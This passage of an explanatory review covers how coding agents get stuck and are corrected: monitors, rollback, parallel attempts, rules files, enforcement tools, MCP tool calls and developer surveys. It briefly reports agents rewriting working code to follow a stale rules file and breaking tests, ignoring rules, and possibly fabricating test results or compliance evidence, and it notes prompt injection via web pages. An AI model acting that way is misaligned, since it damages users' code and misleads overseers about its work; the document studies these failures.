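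The live test probably understates how much advice helps the runs that receive it, because most sessions had nothing to correct. If 29% of sessions received advice and accounted for the whole 4.2% fall in engineer interventions, then interventions in those sessions would have fallen by about 14%, assuming they otherwise needed an average amount of help. That would be useful, though far less than a 91% recovery rate suggests. None of the measures shows whether the finished code was correct.

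### Why advice fails

Four members of the Wink team sorted a sample of the runs that did not recover. In 37% the agent ignored the advice, in 22% it ended the task too early, and in 11% it misjudged its own state. Faults in the editor or tools accounted for 19%, and difficult merge conflicts for 11%. None of these categories covers bad advice, so the agents may sometimes have been right to ignore it.

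*Cadence*, the paper on a monitor that varies how often it checks, attributes 58% of 284 failed runs to the monitor. It misdiagnosed the bug in 27% of the runs and proposed a wrong or vague repair in 23%, and in 8% the agent finished before the first check. Agents completely ignored good advice in only 3% of the failures, but in 39% they accepted it and did not fully carry it out.

Current models have trouble diagnosing failed runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each one. The best model found the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time, which may be close enough for useful advice.

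Noticing a mistake may not help an agent much either. In the same study, software agents solved the task 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed their first mistake. Agents on terminal tasks succeeded 18% of the time when they noticed it and 16% when they did not. Agents may tend to notice the mistakes that are hardest to fix, so this is weak evidence about whether noticing helps, but it suggests that advice should include a workable next step as well as a warning.

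### Stronger monitors and stronger agents

The monitor in *Cadence* reads the agent's next action before the action runs. If the run is going reasonably well, the monitor lets the action go ahead and adds advice. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the action and tells the agent to try again.

One task was to make the web framework Django clear an object's primary key after deleting the object. Django has a standard deletion path and a faster one for objects with no dependencies. The bug was in the faster path, but the agent changed the standard one, an error that no repetition rule would have caught. The monitor detected it when the agent tried to submit, discarded the submission and directed the agent to the faster path, where the fix worked.

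The gains on SWE-bench Lite depended heavily on the agent's model. GPT-5.2 was the monitor in each case:

| Agent's model | Solved alone | Solved with *Cadence* | Tokens per task, alone and with *Cadence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0% | 42.3% | 1.42 and 1.03 million |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.7% | 52.7% | 0.83 and 0.96 million |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.3% | 53.0% | 0.35 and 0.46 million |

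The gain fell from 25 percentage points with the weakest agent to under five with the strongest, partly because GPT-5-mini finished sooner, which left fewer chances for the monitor to step in. GPT-5.2 is newer and probably stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so much of the largest gain may come from having a better model diagnose the bug. A fairer comparison would include GPT-5.2 doing the whole task alone.

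The same study compared several ways of intervening, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash in mini-swe-agent:

| Intervention | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| Fixed messages triggered by rules | 24.0% |
| Model-written advice triggered by rules (LivePlan) | 26.7% |
| Advice every five steps, as in Wink | 34.0% |
| *Cadence*, always adding advice | 35.0% |
| *Cadence*, always discarding the action | 38.0% |
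| *Cadence*, choosing between the two | 42.3% |

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), which introduced LivePlan, also found that it beat an unmonitored agent. LivePlan did much better in Moatless, a harness with structured tools, where it solved 35.3% of tasks. *Cadence* solved 39.7% there, but the difference could be due to chance. The varying schedule seems mainly to save tokens. Checking every five steps, with the same ability to discard actions, solved 42.0% of tasks but used 17% more tokens.

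Reviewers also tend to give interventions too much credit in hindsight. Two experts identified 112 solved runs in which they thought the agent would probably have failed without *Cadence*, but the agent had solved 22 of those tasks without it.

### Small monitors, and a re-test of SWE-PRM

A small model can serve as a monitor. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to check every action before it runs, then allow it, redirect the agent or pause to ask a person. During training, a larger teacher model had access to what happened after each action, and the small model learned to match the teacher's decisions without that information.

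On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the larger monitor raised Qwen3-Coder's success rate from 30% to 44%, Devstral's from 20% to 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 60% to 66%. Sonnet's gain was only three tasks, and total token use rose by 58%, although the monitor's own tokens are cheap. The results are also sensitive to chance. When the researchers reused some of the monitor's earlier computation to save time, which should not have affected its decisions, Qwen3-Coder solved 18 tasks instead of 22.

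Zhao and colleagues also re-tested SWE-PRM, a 2025 system by Gandhi and colleagues that comments every five steps on inefficiencies such as redundant exploration and loops. Qwen3-Coder's success rate fell from 30% to 20% when a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the comments, and the researchers judged only three of the monitor's 284 interventions helpful. Devstral's rate rose from 20% to 24% with the same monitor. These differences could be due to chance, and a model that small is a poor test of the SWE-PRM method, but the results do show that frequent comments from a weak monitor may not help.

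### Ledger: a record of what is still true

Some corrections need no second model. Ledger, a system by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, keeps a record of which files the agent has read, what it has changed and which commands it has run. Each edit advances a counter for that file, so Ledger can tell whether an earlier reading is still current. In the duration bug, it would work roughly like this:

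```
step  action             what Ledger does
 2    read duration.py   runs it and records the reading
 3    edit duration.py   runs it and advances the counter
 4    read duration.py   runs it, because the file has changed
 5    read duration.py   skips it and points back to step 4
 6    run tests          runs it
 7    run tests          runs it, but adds a note: no edits since step 6
```

Ledger also shows the model a short summary of this record before each step. If the agent requests a file again after Ledger has pointed it to the earlier reading, Ledger allows the request, which prevents the two from repeating the same exchange in a loop.

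On all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Ledger raised success and lowered cost:

| Agent | Solved alone | Solved with Ledger | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini in mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 64.2% | −28.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 in mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 81.0% | −31.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 in Codex | 74.8% | 78.2% | −24.4% |

Each figure comes from one run per task, but all three gains are statistically significant. With MiniMax M2.5 in mini-swe-agent, the summary alone raised the number of solved tasks from 379 to 385, and checking commands alone raised it to 402. With GPT-5 mini, either part alone produced almost the whole gain.

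Why Ledger works is less clear. In Codex, repeated reads of unchanged code fell by only 6% but costs fell by 24%, so most of the saving must have come from something else, such as shorter runs. *DeLoop* also found that refusing repeated calls barely changed the success rate of the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Ledger may help more when the model is strong enough to do something useful once it stops repeating itself. Ledger cannot help an agent that keeps making new edits to billing.py when the fault is elsewhere, because it does not check whether a repair makes sense.

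*openJiuwen* (2026), from a team at Huawei, describes a harness with a wider set of corrections than Ledger. The harness collapses repeated unproductive steps in the history, feeds errors from code analysis back to the model and can end a task with the verdict "blocked". With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 79.2% for the best public leaderboard systems included in the paper's comparison. With Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, it effectively tied with Claude Code, scoring 84.0% to Claude Code's 83.8%.

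These trials compare whole systems with different prompts and tools. The researchers did not switch off individual features, so the scores cannot show whether any correction helped. The researchers also report no costs.

### When correction does more harm than good

An intervention can rescue a failing run, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) uses a simple model of this trade-off. Let *f* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it disrupts. The intervention helps overall if *fr* is greater than (1 − *f*)*d*, which means

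*f* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

The paper tested automatic correction on tasks other than coding. On a question-answering benchmark where agents already succeeded 57–70% of the time, neither advice nor rollback improved on the unassisted agent for any model. In a simulated household, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, which was above the break-even failure rate of 82%, so the break-even calculation predicted a gain from correction.

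The coding trials above report enough detail for the same calculation:

| Intervention and agent | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger, MiniMax M2.5 in mini-swe-agent | 38 of 121 | 12 of 379 | 9% |
| Ledger, GPT-5 mini | 59 of 219 | 19 of 281 | 20% |
| Zhao and colleagues' 1.7B monitor, Qwen3-Coder | 8 of 35 | 1 of 15 | 23% |
| SWE-PRM with a 1.7B model, Qwen3-Coder | 1 of 35 | 6 of 15 | 93% |

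These estimates are rough because some tasks would have changed outcome on any second attempt, but they show why a correction that helps a weak agent can harm a strong one. If a new model fails only 15% of its tasks, an intervention with a break-even rate of 20% would do more harm than good. However, the rates can change with the model. Ledger disrupted fewer successes with the stronger MiniMax M2.5, which lowered its break-even rate.

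### Rollback

Advice from a monitor leaves the agent's earlier changes in place. If the agent has spent 38 steps fitting its program around a library that discards seconds, it still has to remove those changes, even if the monitor explains the problem perfectly. Rollback removes them by returning the project to its state before the agent chose the library.

Restoring the code is often not enough, because an agent may also have installed packages, changed a database or started a service. *Returning to Development States* (2026) notes that an ordinary record of code changes misses these changes, and proposes snapshots of the whole machine. The agent's history also has to match the restored machine. Pakhomov and colleagues found that models did worse when their history showed a correct value but the wrong one was still stored.

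However, if rollback erases all trace of the failure, the agent may make the same mistake again. In Gumaan's experiments with small models, deleting a failed call led to more exact repeats than any other treatment. Newer designs therefore keep some record of the failure. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent gives a reason when it calls a rollback tool, then returns to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the machine's state together and adds a memory of earlier attempts.

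Deciding how far back to go can also be hard. *HerAgent* (2026), which installs the software a project needs, divides the work into blocks and saves a checkpoint after each. It first tries to repair the failed block, and goes back to an earlier one only if the evidence suggests the problem started there. *SetupX* (2026), which does similar work, lets the agent undo several fixes at once, because a fix that seems to work can cause a conflict several steps later. *PAUSE* (2026) restarts failed runs from just before the first edit to the source code, with a new plan from another model. This is a promising place to restart, since Shen and colleagues found that the biggest loss usually came no later than the first edit.

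Finding the best point to return to usually requires information that an agent does not have during a run. To find that point, Shen and colleagues had to run many continuations and test the results. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains agents by branching from earlier points in failed attempts, likewise uses feedback from completed attempts to choose where to branch.

### Several attempts in parallel

Running an agent several times avoids the need to repair a bad run, provided there is a way to pick out a good one. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with four billion parameters, to judge each step of a run after it has finished, so it does not intervene while the agent is working. Given several attempts at the same task, Scout selects the one most likely to be correct.

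Selection with Scout reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Verified it reached 78.0%. Rahman and colleagues compare this with Opus 4.6's 75.6%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.8% in one attempt, so the gain over the best single agent is 1.2 percentage points. Most of Scout's training runs came from Terminal-Bench, so it may have learned about some of the tasks as well as about mistakes in general. On biology problems, which were not in its training data, selection raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

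The method is expensive because it makes about three attempts per task on SWE-bench and five on Terminal-Bench. It also helps less when the same tasks fail every time. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. If it has a 90% chance on half the tasks and 10% on the rest, the average is still 50%, but at least one of three attempts will succeed only about 64% of the time.

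### Comparing the ways out

The interventions with a direct comparison against an unassisted agent have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Way out | Models tested | Result against the control |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Cadence*) | 17% to 35% of tasks solved |
| Advice | Meta's live traffic, not separated by model (Nanda and colleagues) | 4% fewer engineer interventions; correctness not measured |
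| Discarding an action and trying again | Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Cadence*) | 17% to 38% solved |
| Discarding, with the option to ask a person | Qwen3-Coder, Devstral, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Zhao and colleagues) | Gains of 14, 10 and 6 points on 50 tasks |
| Rollback | Qwen-3-8B and others, on tasks other than coding (*Accurate Failure Prediction*) | No gain in question answering, where agents mostly succeeded |
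| Several attempts | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash (Rahman and colleagues) | 1 to 8 points above the best single attempt |

Trials of giving the agent a fresh context have had mixed results. Restarts helped on LoopsBench, but the agent was also told that work remained, so the fresh context may not have caused the gain. The small trial in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* was inconclusive.

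Switching to a different model could help if the first one keeps making the same wrong diagnosis. None of the trials above tested switching by itself. *Cadence* comes closest, because a second model supplies the diagnosis while the first keeps doing the work. Its results with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that a stronger model can rescue many runs, but they don't show whether that model should take over completely.

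Stopping a run saves money but cannot complete the task. It also requires a more accurate detector than giving advice does, because a mistaken stop ends a run that would have succeeded, while unnecessary advice usually does little harm. In a preliminary test for *Cadence*, GPT-5-mini received advice every three steps and still solved at least 88% of the tasks it had solved alone.

Pausing to ask a person is less drastic, and it can help when the agent lacks information that only the person has. Zhao and colleagues tested their monitor on 100 tasks from which important details had been removed, but the agent could ask for them. Qwen3-Coder's success rate rose from 23% to 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose only from 58% to 61%.

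## Controlled tests of rules files and tool connections

Monitors and rollback act after an agent starts to go wrong, but developers can also prepare it beforehand by writing down what it should know in a rules file or by connecting it to outside sources such as logs. Controlled tests of rules files have mostly measured whether agents solve more tasks and what that costs, while tests of tool connections have focused more on whether agents can use the tools at all.

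### A rules file and how it reaches the model

A rules file contains standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of a session. It is usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. One for the scheduling program might look like this:

```
# Scheduling program

duration.py turns text into minutes. billing.py makes invoices.

- Run `pytest tests/unit`. The full suite takes 20 minutes.
- Store money as whole cents.
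- Use print() for progress messages.
- Ask before changing the database.
```

The opening sentences describe the code, and the list tells the agent what to do. Real files are often much longer.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe how such a file enters the context in Claude Code:

1. The system prompt, written by Anthropic, comes first.
2. Claude Code then adds a user message with the developer's personal rules file, followed by the project's. An introduction tells the model that these instructions override its default behaviour.
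3. The developer's request follows.
4. The code itself arrives only when the agent opens a file, as the output of a tool.

Codex does much the same, without the emphatic introduction. The order in which text appears matters less than whether it is labeled as instructions. AI companies train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that malicious text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of the agent. As a result, an agent can give a line in the rules file more weight than the code it describes.

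Everything in the rules file takes up context in every session. Developers can move longer instructions into what Claude Code calls skills. As *Cortex* (2026) explains, only a short description of each skill stays in context, and the full text loads when the agent or the user calls for it.

### Three studies of whether the files help

The largest of the three studies, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026), tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new ones from 12 less popular Python projects. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The developers of the 12 projects had already written rules files. The study compared these with no file and with files that the agents' own models wrote.

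These are averages over the four agents:

| | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite tasks solved | 48.8% | 48.3% | |
| New tasks solved | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Change in cost, SWE-bench Lite | | +20% | |
| Change in cost, new tasks | | +23% | +19% |

Neither developers' files nor model-written ones changed the success rate significantly compared with no file, but developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones, by about four points. The success rate was 2.4 points higher with developers' files than with no file. The reported p-value of 0.21 implies a margin of error of very roughly four points, so the true effect could be slightly negative or as large as six points.

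The extra cost came largely from agents following the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Removing the section on testing from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks by 21%, with no significant change in success.

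Most model-written files also included an overview of the project, which did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Agents can presumably learn most of what an overview contains by listing the files and reading the documentation. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, model-written files raised the success of the three agents tested by an average of 2.7%. A generated file may therefore be useful in a project with almost no documentation, and redundant elsewhere.

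A study published a month earlier seems to contradict the results on cost. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 small pull requests from ten projects. With the project's AGENTS.md file in place, the median time fell by 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds. Median output fell by 17%, but the median token total, including input, rose by about 1%.

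The researchers did not score whether the changes were correct. They reviewed 50 of the tasks to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt, but this review would not reveal a subtle mistake. An agent that finished sooner because it skipped a necessary check would look more efficient on these measures.

In July, Khatri (2026) tried to settle the disagreement in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, using 17 tasks from three projects. Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: no file, the full file in every prompt, or wiki pages to consult when needed. Claude passed 25 of 45 runs with the full file and 24 with no file, while Codex passed 29 of 51 with the full file and 30 with no file. The wiki didn't help either.

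| Study | Agents | Tasks | What it measured | Effect of developers' files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex | 124, at most 100 changed lines each | Time and tokens | Median time down 28.64% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex with two models, Qwen Code | 138 | Tests passed, steps and cost | Success up 2.4 points (could be chance); cost up 19% |
| Khatri | Claude Code, Codex | 17, with three attempts each | Tests passed, time and tokens | One run either way |

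Khatri's study is too small to settle the question of correctness. Khatri calculates that it would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The study's most useful evidence comes from near misses, the runs that failed only a few tests. In one, the agent needed to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead retried after the failure. A general rules file would not have covered that choice. In 36 further runs on two such tasks, adding the file never turned a consistent failure into a success.

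The use of Codex in one earlier study and Claude in the other doesn't explain why their results disagreed, though Khatri suggests it is part of the reason. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with a closely related model, and found that it took more steps and did more reasoning when it had a rules file.

The files' contents are a more promising explanation. One of Khatri's three projects has a rules file with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished 23% sooner with it. This comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, so it could be chance. But it makes sense that a warning about a slow command would save time while a general instruction to test thoroughly would add time. If so, the average effect of "a rules file" depends heavily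 on which files a study includes.

The three studies provide little evidence about loops, because most of the runs were short. The median run in the study by Lulla and colleagues lasted under two minutes, and GPT-5.2 averaged 12 to 14 steps in the one by Gloaguen and colleagues. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 41 to 57 steps, which is long enough to get stuck, but the main outcome was whether the tests passed. The rules files did cause one kind of repetition, as GPT-5.1 mini sometimes searched for the file and read it several times even though its contents were already in the context.

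A direct test would give agents much longer tasks and a rule aimed at loops, such as having to write down a different explanation after three failed repairs. Gumaan's small models repeated failed calls despite an instruction not to, but current models might do better.

### Why agents can follow rules and still break them often

Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that agents follow their rules files well. This is compatible with the finding that broken constraints made up 38% of the failures developers objected to in real sessions, because the 38% is a share of complaints and could be just as high if agents followed nearly every rule. The test on uv was also easy to pass, since it measured how often agents used a tool that the file named, not whether they obeyed every line.

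Models break many more rules in more demanding tests. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, followed 85.9% of the rules that applied, and the weakest followed 72.1%. If 20 rules apply to a task, a model with the best score breaks almost three of them on average. If the lapses were independent, it would follow all 20 only about 5% of the time. A developer might therefore see a broken rule in nearly every session, even if the agent follows most of the rules.

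Some of this compliance is coincidence, because a model may do what a rule asks without having read it. Huang and colleagues ran tasks without the rules to see how models behaved by default. Every model did worse on rules that went against its default behavior, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Another model judged most of the results, so the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that models did worse on these rules.

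Rules that apply many times are even harder to keep. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used 1,650 Claude Code sessions to test a trivial rule to start every new or changed function with a particular comment. No model wrote the comment without the rule, and Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7% of functions when the rule was in a 250-line file.

McMillan then varied the features that developers are often advised to get right. Compliance was between 60% and 68% for files of 25 to 500 lines, and between 62% and 68% for different positions of the rule in the file. Adding a second file that contradicted the rule made no detectable difference. The task had a much larger effect on compliance. Sonnet followed the rule in 71% of functions when it built a new dashboard, but in 45% when it changed an existing sidebar.

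The odds that the agent followed the rule also fell during a session, by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. Ten such drops would lower compliance from 67.7% to about 54%. The actual decline was irregular, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan had not planned to test for this effect, so another study should confirm it. But it fits the experience of developers who see an agent follow a rule at first and later stop following it.

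Newer models may be better at following rules. In the same study, Opus 4.7 followed the rule in 82% of functions when it produced code. However, it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with extra thinking switched on, so the improvement may not come from the model alone.

### When the rules file is wrong

An agent that follows its rules file can do harm if the file is out of date. Suppose the scheduling program has switched from `print()` to a logging library, but nobody has updated the file. Every new session then starts with a false statement about the code.

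Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the rules file specified another. They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol, both recent models, on these projects. The agents' choices matched the rules file 90.1% of the time and the code 4.2% of the time.

Claude Code named the conflict in its final report in 79 of 80 runs, but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to follow the file, and in 17 of those the code no longer passed the project's original tests.

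Adding one sentence to the developer's personal rules file nearly reversed the result. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and neither agent rewrote existing code. All 160 runs passed their tests, compared with 89.4% of runs without the sentence.

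This is strong evidence that the agents could see the right answer but gave it too little weight. However, the experiment covers only cases where the file is the outdated source. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't yet changed the old code, the file is right, and an agent following the same sentence would copy the old code. Asking the agent to report inconsistencies is useful in both cases, because a person can then decide which source to follow.

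Outdated rules files seem to be common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after their first commit. Some of those files may still be accurate, but a checking tool flagged 23% of 356 public repositories for rules files that referred to code that no longer existed.

Such a line gives an agent on a long task false information in the form of an instruction. If the scheduling program's rules file said that billing.py turns text into minutes, the agent would have a reason to keep repairing billing.py even if the fault was elsewhere. The experiment did not test this, since its conflicts were about conventions rather than the location of a fault. But an agent that notices a conflict and still follows the file could easily do the same with a wrong description of the program.

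### Rules that code enforces

Developers can also have a program check the rules, so that the result depends less on the model's attention. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that has language models turn a rules file into small checking programs. The rules file for Microsoft's editor VS Code, for instance, forbids the command `npm run compile`. ContextCov enforces this as follows:

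1. It puts a small program called `npm` ahead of the real one in the list of places where the computer looks for commands.
2. When the agent runs `npm run compile`, the computer starts this substitute.
3. The substitute compares the command with the rules and finds that it is forbidden.
4. It blocks the command and returns an error that quotes the rule and says what to do instead.
5. If the command is allowed, the substitute passes it on to the real `npm`.

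Other checks examine the structure of the code or the links between its files.

Codex's model GPT-5.2, running in the OpenCode harness, attempted the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks in three ways:

| | Rules file only | Comments from a second model | ContextCov's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final change broke no checked rule | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Used all five rounds of feedback | | 28% | 10% |

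The compliance figures are biased towards ContextCov because the same checks both guided the agent and produced the score. People judged only 83% of a sample of violations that the checks reported in existing code to be genuine. The number of tasks solved is a fairer measure because it was determined by the benchmark's own tests. With ContextCov, the agent solved 13 more tasks than with the rules file alone, a statistically significant gain. Part of the gain may come from the extra rounds of work rather than from the rules, although the second model's comments also gave the agent extra rounds and did not help.

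The last row is one of the few results on rules that are relevant to loops. When a second model wrote the comments, the agent often kept failing to resolve the same one until it ran out of rounds. A program that reports a broken rule with the file and line number gives the agent a specific problem to fix, and stops reporting it once it is fixed.

Many rules, such as asking before changing the database, leave no trace in the finished code. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles these by attaching rules to the steps of the agent's plan. The agent must submit evidence that it followed each strict rule before it can mark a step as complete. If evidence is missing, the system blocks completion and lists the rules that still need it.

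In a test of 36 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Cline harness, agents followed 51% of the rules with an ordinary rules file, 68% when the plan also named the relevant rules, and 80% when they had to prove compliance as well. Compliance rose much more for rules about how to work (from 35% to 87%) than for rules about the code (from 59% to 75%). Two software engineers graded the sessions by hand, so these figures don't depend on the agents' own evidence of compliance.

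Sessions with the full system used about four times as many tokens. The agents also completed more of the requested features, 77% compared with 64%, but with one run per task, the difference could be due to chance.

An agent that fabricates test results could presumably fabricate evidence for Zoro too, unless the developer also requires a test that Zoro can run. For the database rule, giving the agent a read-only account would be more reliable.

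### One MCP call, step by step

Rules files contain what a developer knew in advance, while a tool connection lets the agent look up current information, such as an error in a running service. Many connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The outside system runs a small program, called an MCP server, that the harness communicates with.

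Suppose the scheduling program sends its logs to an outside service. One call would work like this:

1. When the session starts, the harness asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a name, a description and the expected inputs for each, including one called `search_logs`.
2. The harness makes these descriptions available to the model.
3. During the task, the model decides that it needs the logs and writes a call with the inputs filled in.
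4. The harness checks whether the agent has permission and sends the server this message:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_logs",
            "arguments": {"service": "billing", "text": "1h30m"}}}
```

5. The server searches the logs and returns the matching lines, or an error if the inputs are wrong.
6. The harness adds the reply to the context, and the model reads it in its next step.

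The protocol standardises the request and the reply, but the model still has to choose the right tool, fill in the inputs and interpret the reply.

### What connections add and what they cost

The benefit of a tool connection depends on whether the agent could get the information another way. An agent with a command line can already read a log file on its own machine, so a connection to the same file adds little. The benefit should be largest for information the agent can't otherwise get, such as errors from a live service or a colleague's design notes.

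Related experiments suggest how much such information can help. Feedback from the tests more than tripled Opus 4.6's success rate on LongCLI-Bench. A rules file brought only a small gain when it was the only documentation, so background information may help much less. Neither experiment tested MCP. A direct test would give an agent the same tasks with and without a connection, including tasks where the connection holds nothing useful, to measure the drawbacks as well.

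The most predictable drawback of connecting tools is that their descriptions take up context. In November 2025, Anthropic gave the example of five connected services with 58 tools, whose descriptions used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had done anything. That is more than a quarter of a 200,000-token context window, or about 5% of a million-token one. Anthropic also said the most common failures were choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names.

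Its remedy, called tool search, leaves most tool descriptions out of the context. The model gets one tool for searching the others, and the harness loads full descriptions only for the tools the search finds. Anthropic reported that this cut the tokens used for descriptions by 85%. In its own tests with large collections of tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The stronger model already handled long tool lists better, so it had less to gain, and current models may gain even less. Searching also adds a step, and the model can miss a tool if it searches for the wrong words.

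Agents can also fail after they have found the right tools. MCPMark, a 2025 benchmark, has 127 tasks in systems such as GitHub, Notion and a PostgreSQL database. GPT-5 succeeded in 52.6% of attempts, but it succeeded four times out of four on only 33.9% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would be about 8%, so the model could do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. GPT-5 is well over a year old, and newer models would probably score much higher.

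Tool calls failed in 14% of sampled runs at Meta. A malformed call is often easy to repair because the error message usually shows which input caused the error, but a valid call with a wrong input can do more damage. If the agent searches for the service "invoices" when its name is "billing", the server may return an empty list, and the agent may conclude that nothing went wrong. GPT-5 made a similar mistake when it took an empty reply as proof that it had found the Git repository.

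Instructions in a tool's description may also affect agents less than developers expect. In a small trial with nine models, Huang and colleagues put conflicting rules in different places. Overall, the models followed system prompts, rules files and the user's instructions more often than tool descriptions. If the log tool's description requires checking the logs before any edit but the rules file requires editing first, the agent will probably edit first.

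### One log, two readings

The invented agent that kept repairing billing.py shows what a log can and can't do. It believes that the billing code loses 30 minutes by rounding, and its first repair has just failed. It then searches the logs for "1h30m":

```
14:02:11  billing  received 60 minutes for "1h30m"
14:02:11  billing  rounded 60 to 60
14:02:11  billing  invoice total: 60 minutes
```

The first line settles the matter. The number was already wrong when it reached the billing code, so no change to the rounding can fix it. An agent that understands this can leave the dead end at once:

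```
40  edit billing.py: round up, not down  ->  expected 90, got 60
41  search_logs "1h30m"                  ->  received 60, rounded 60 to 60
42  read duration.py                     ->  returns after the first unit
43  edit duration.py: add up all units   ->  expected 90, got 90
```

But an agent that expects a rounding error may notice only the word "rounded" in the second line:

```
40  edit billing.py: round up, not down  ->  expected 90, got 60
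41  search_logs "1h30m"                  ->  received 60, rounded 60 to 60
42  edit billing.py: remove rounding     ->  expected 90, got 60
43  search_logs "1h30m"                  ->  received 60, total 60
44  edit billing.py: round only the total  ->  expected 90, got 60
```

Both agents made the same valid call and received the same reply. The log appears to support the second agent's wrong diagnosis, so the agent may keep that diagnosis longer than it would have without the log.

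The server could make the misreading less likely by offering a tool that traces one value through the program, since its output could show that duration.py returned 60 before the billing code ran. The developer could also add a rule telling the agent to find the first place where a value is wrong before editing anything. Either change would help only if the agent compared what it found with its own explanation. In the annotated Terminal-Bench runs, agents acted on unchecked assumptions about seven times as often as they misread a command's output, so prompting an agent to check its assumptions at all may matter more than making the log easier to read.

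## Surveys and experiments on human direction

If an agent doesn't question its own diagnosis, a person can do it instead. But "human direction" covers several kinds of help, and an agent can get some of them elsewhere:

| What the agent needs | Example from the scheduling program | Could a test or another model provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer goal | Should invoices round to the minute or the quarter-hour? | Only if someone has written the answer down |
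| A missing fact | Which service stores the invoice logs? | Often, through documents or a tool connection |
| A corrected diagnosis | The fault is in duration.py, not billing.py | Often: a test can rule out a diagnosis, and a stronger model can suggest a better one |
| A decision to abandon an approach | Drop the library that discards seconds | Often, unless dropping it changes the goal |
| Permission for a risky action | Overwrite the stored invoices | A model can screen actions, but only someone with authority can accept the risk |
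| Acceptance of the result | The fix is ready to release | Partly: tests can check behaviour that someone has specified |

A person is hardest to replace when the answer depends on preferences, unwritten knowledge or responsibility for the consequences. Correcting a wrong diagnosis usually requires none of these, and in *Cadence* a second model supplied the correction.

### What developers say they want

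Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. They gave these reasons for stepping in:

| Reason | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
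| It changed more than they had asked | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

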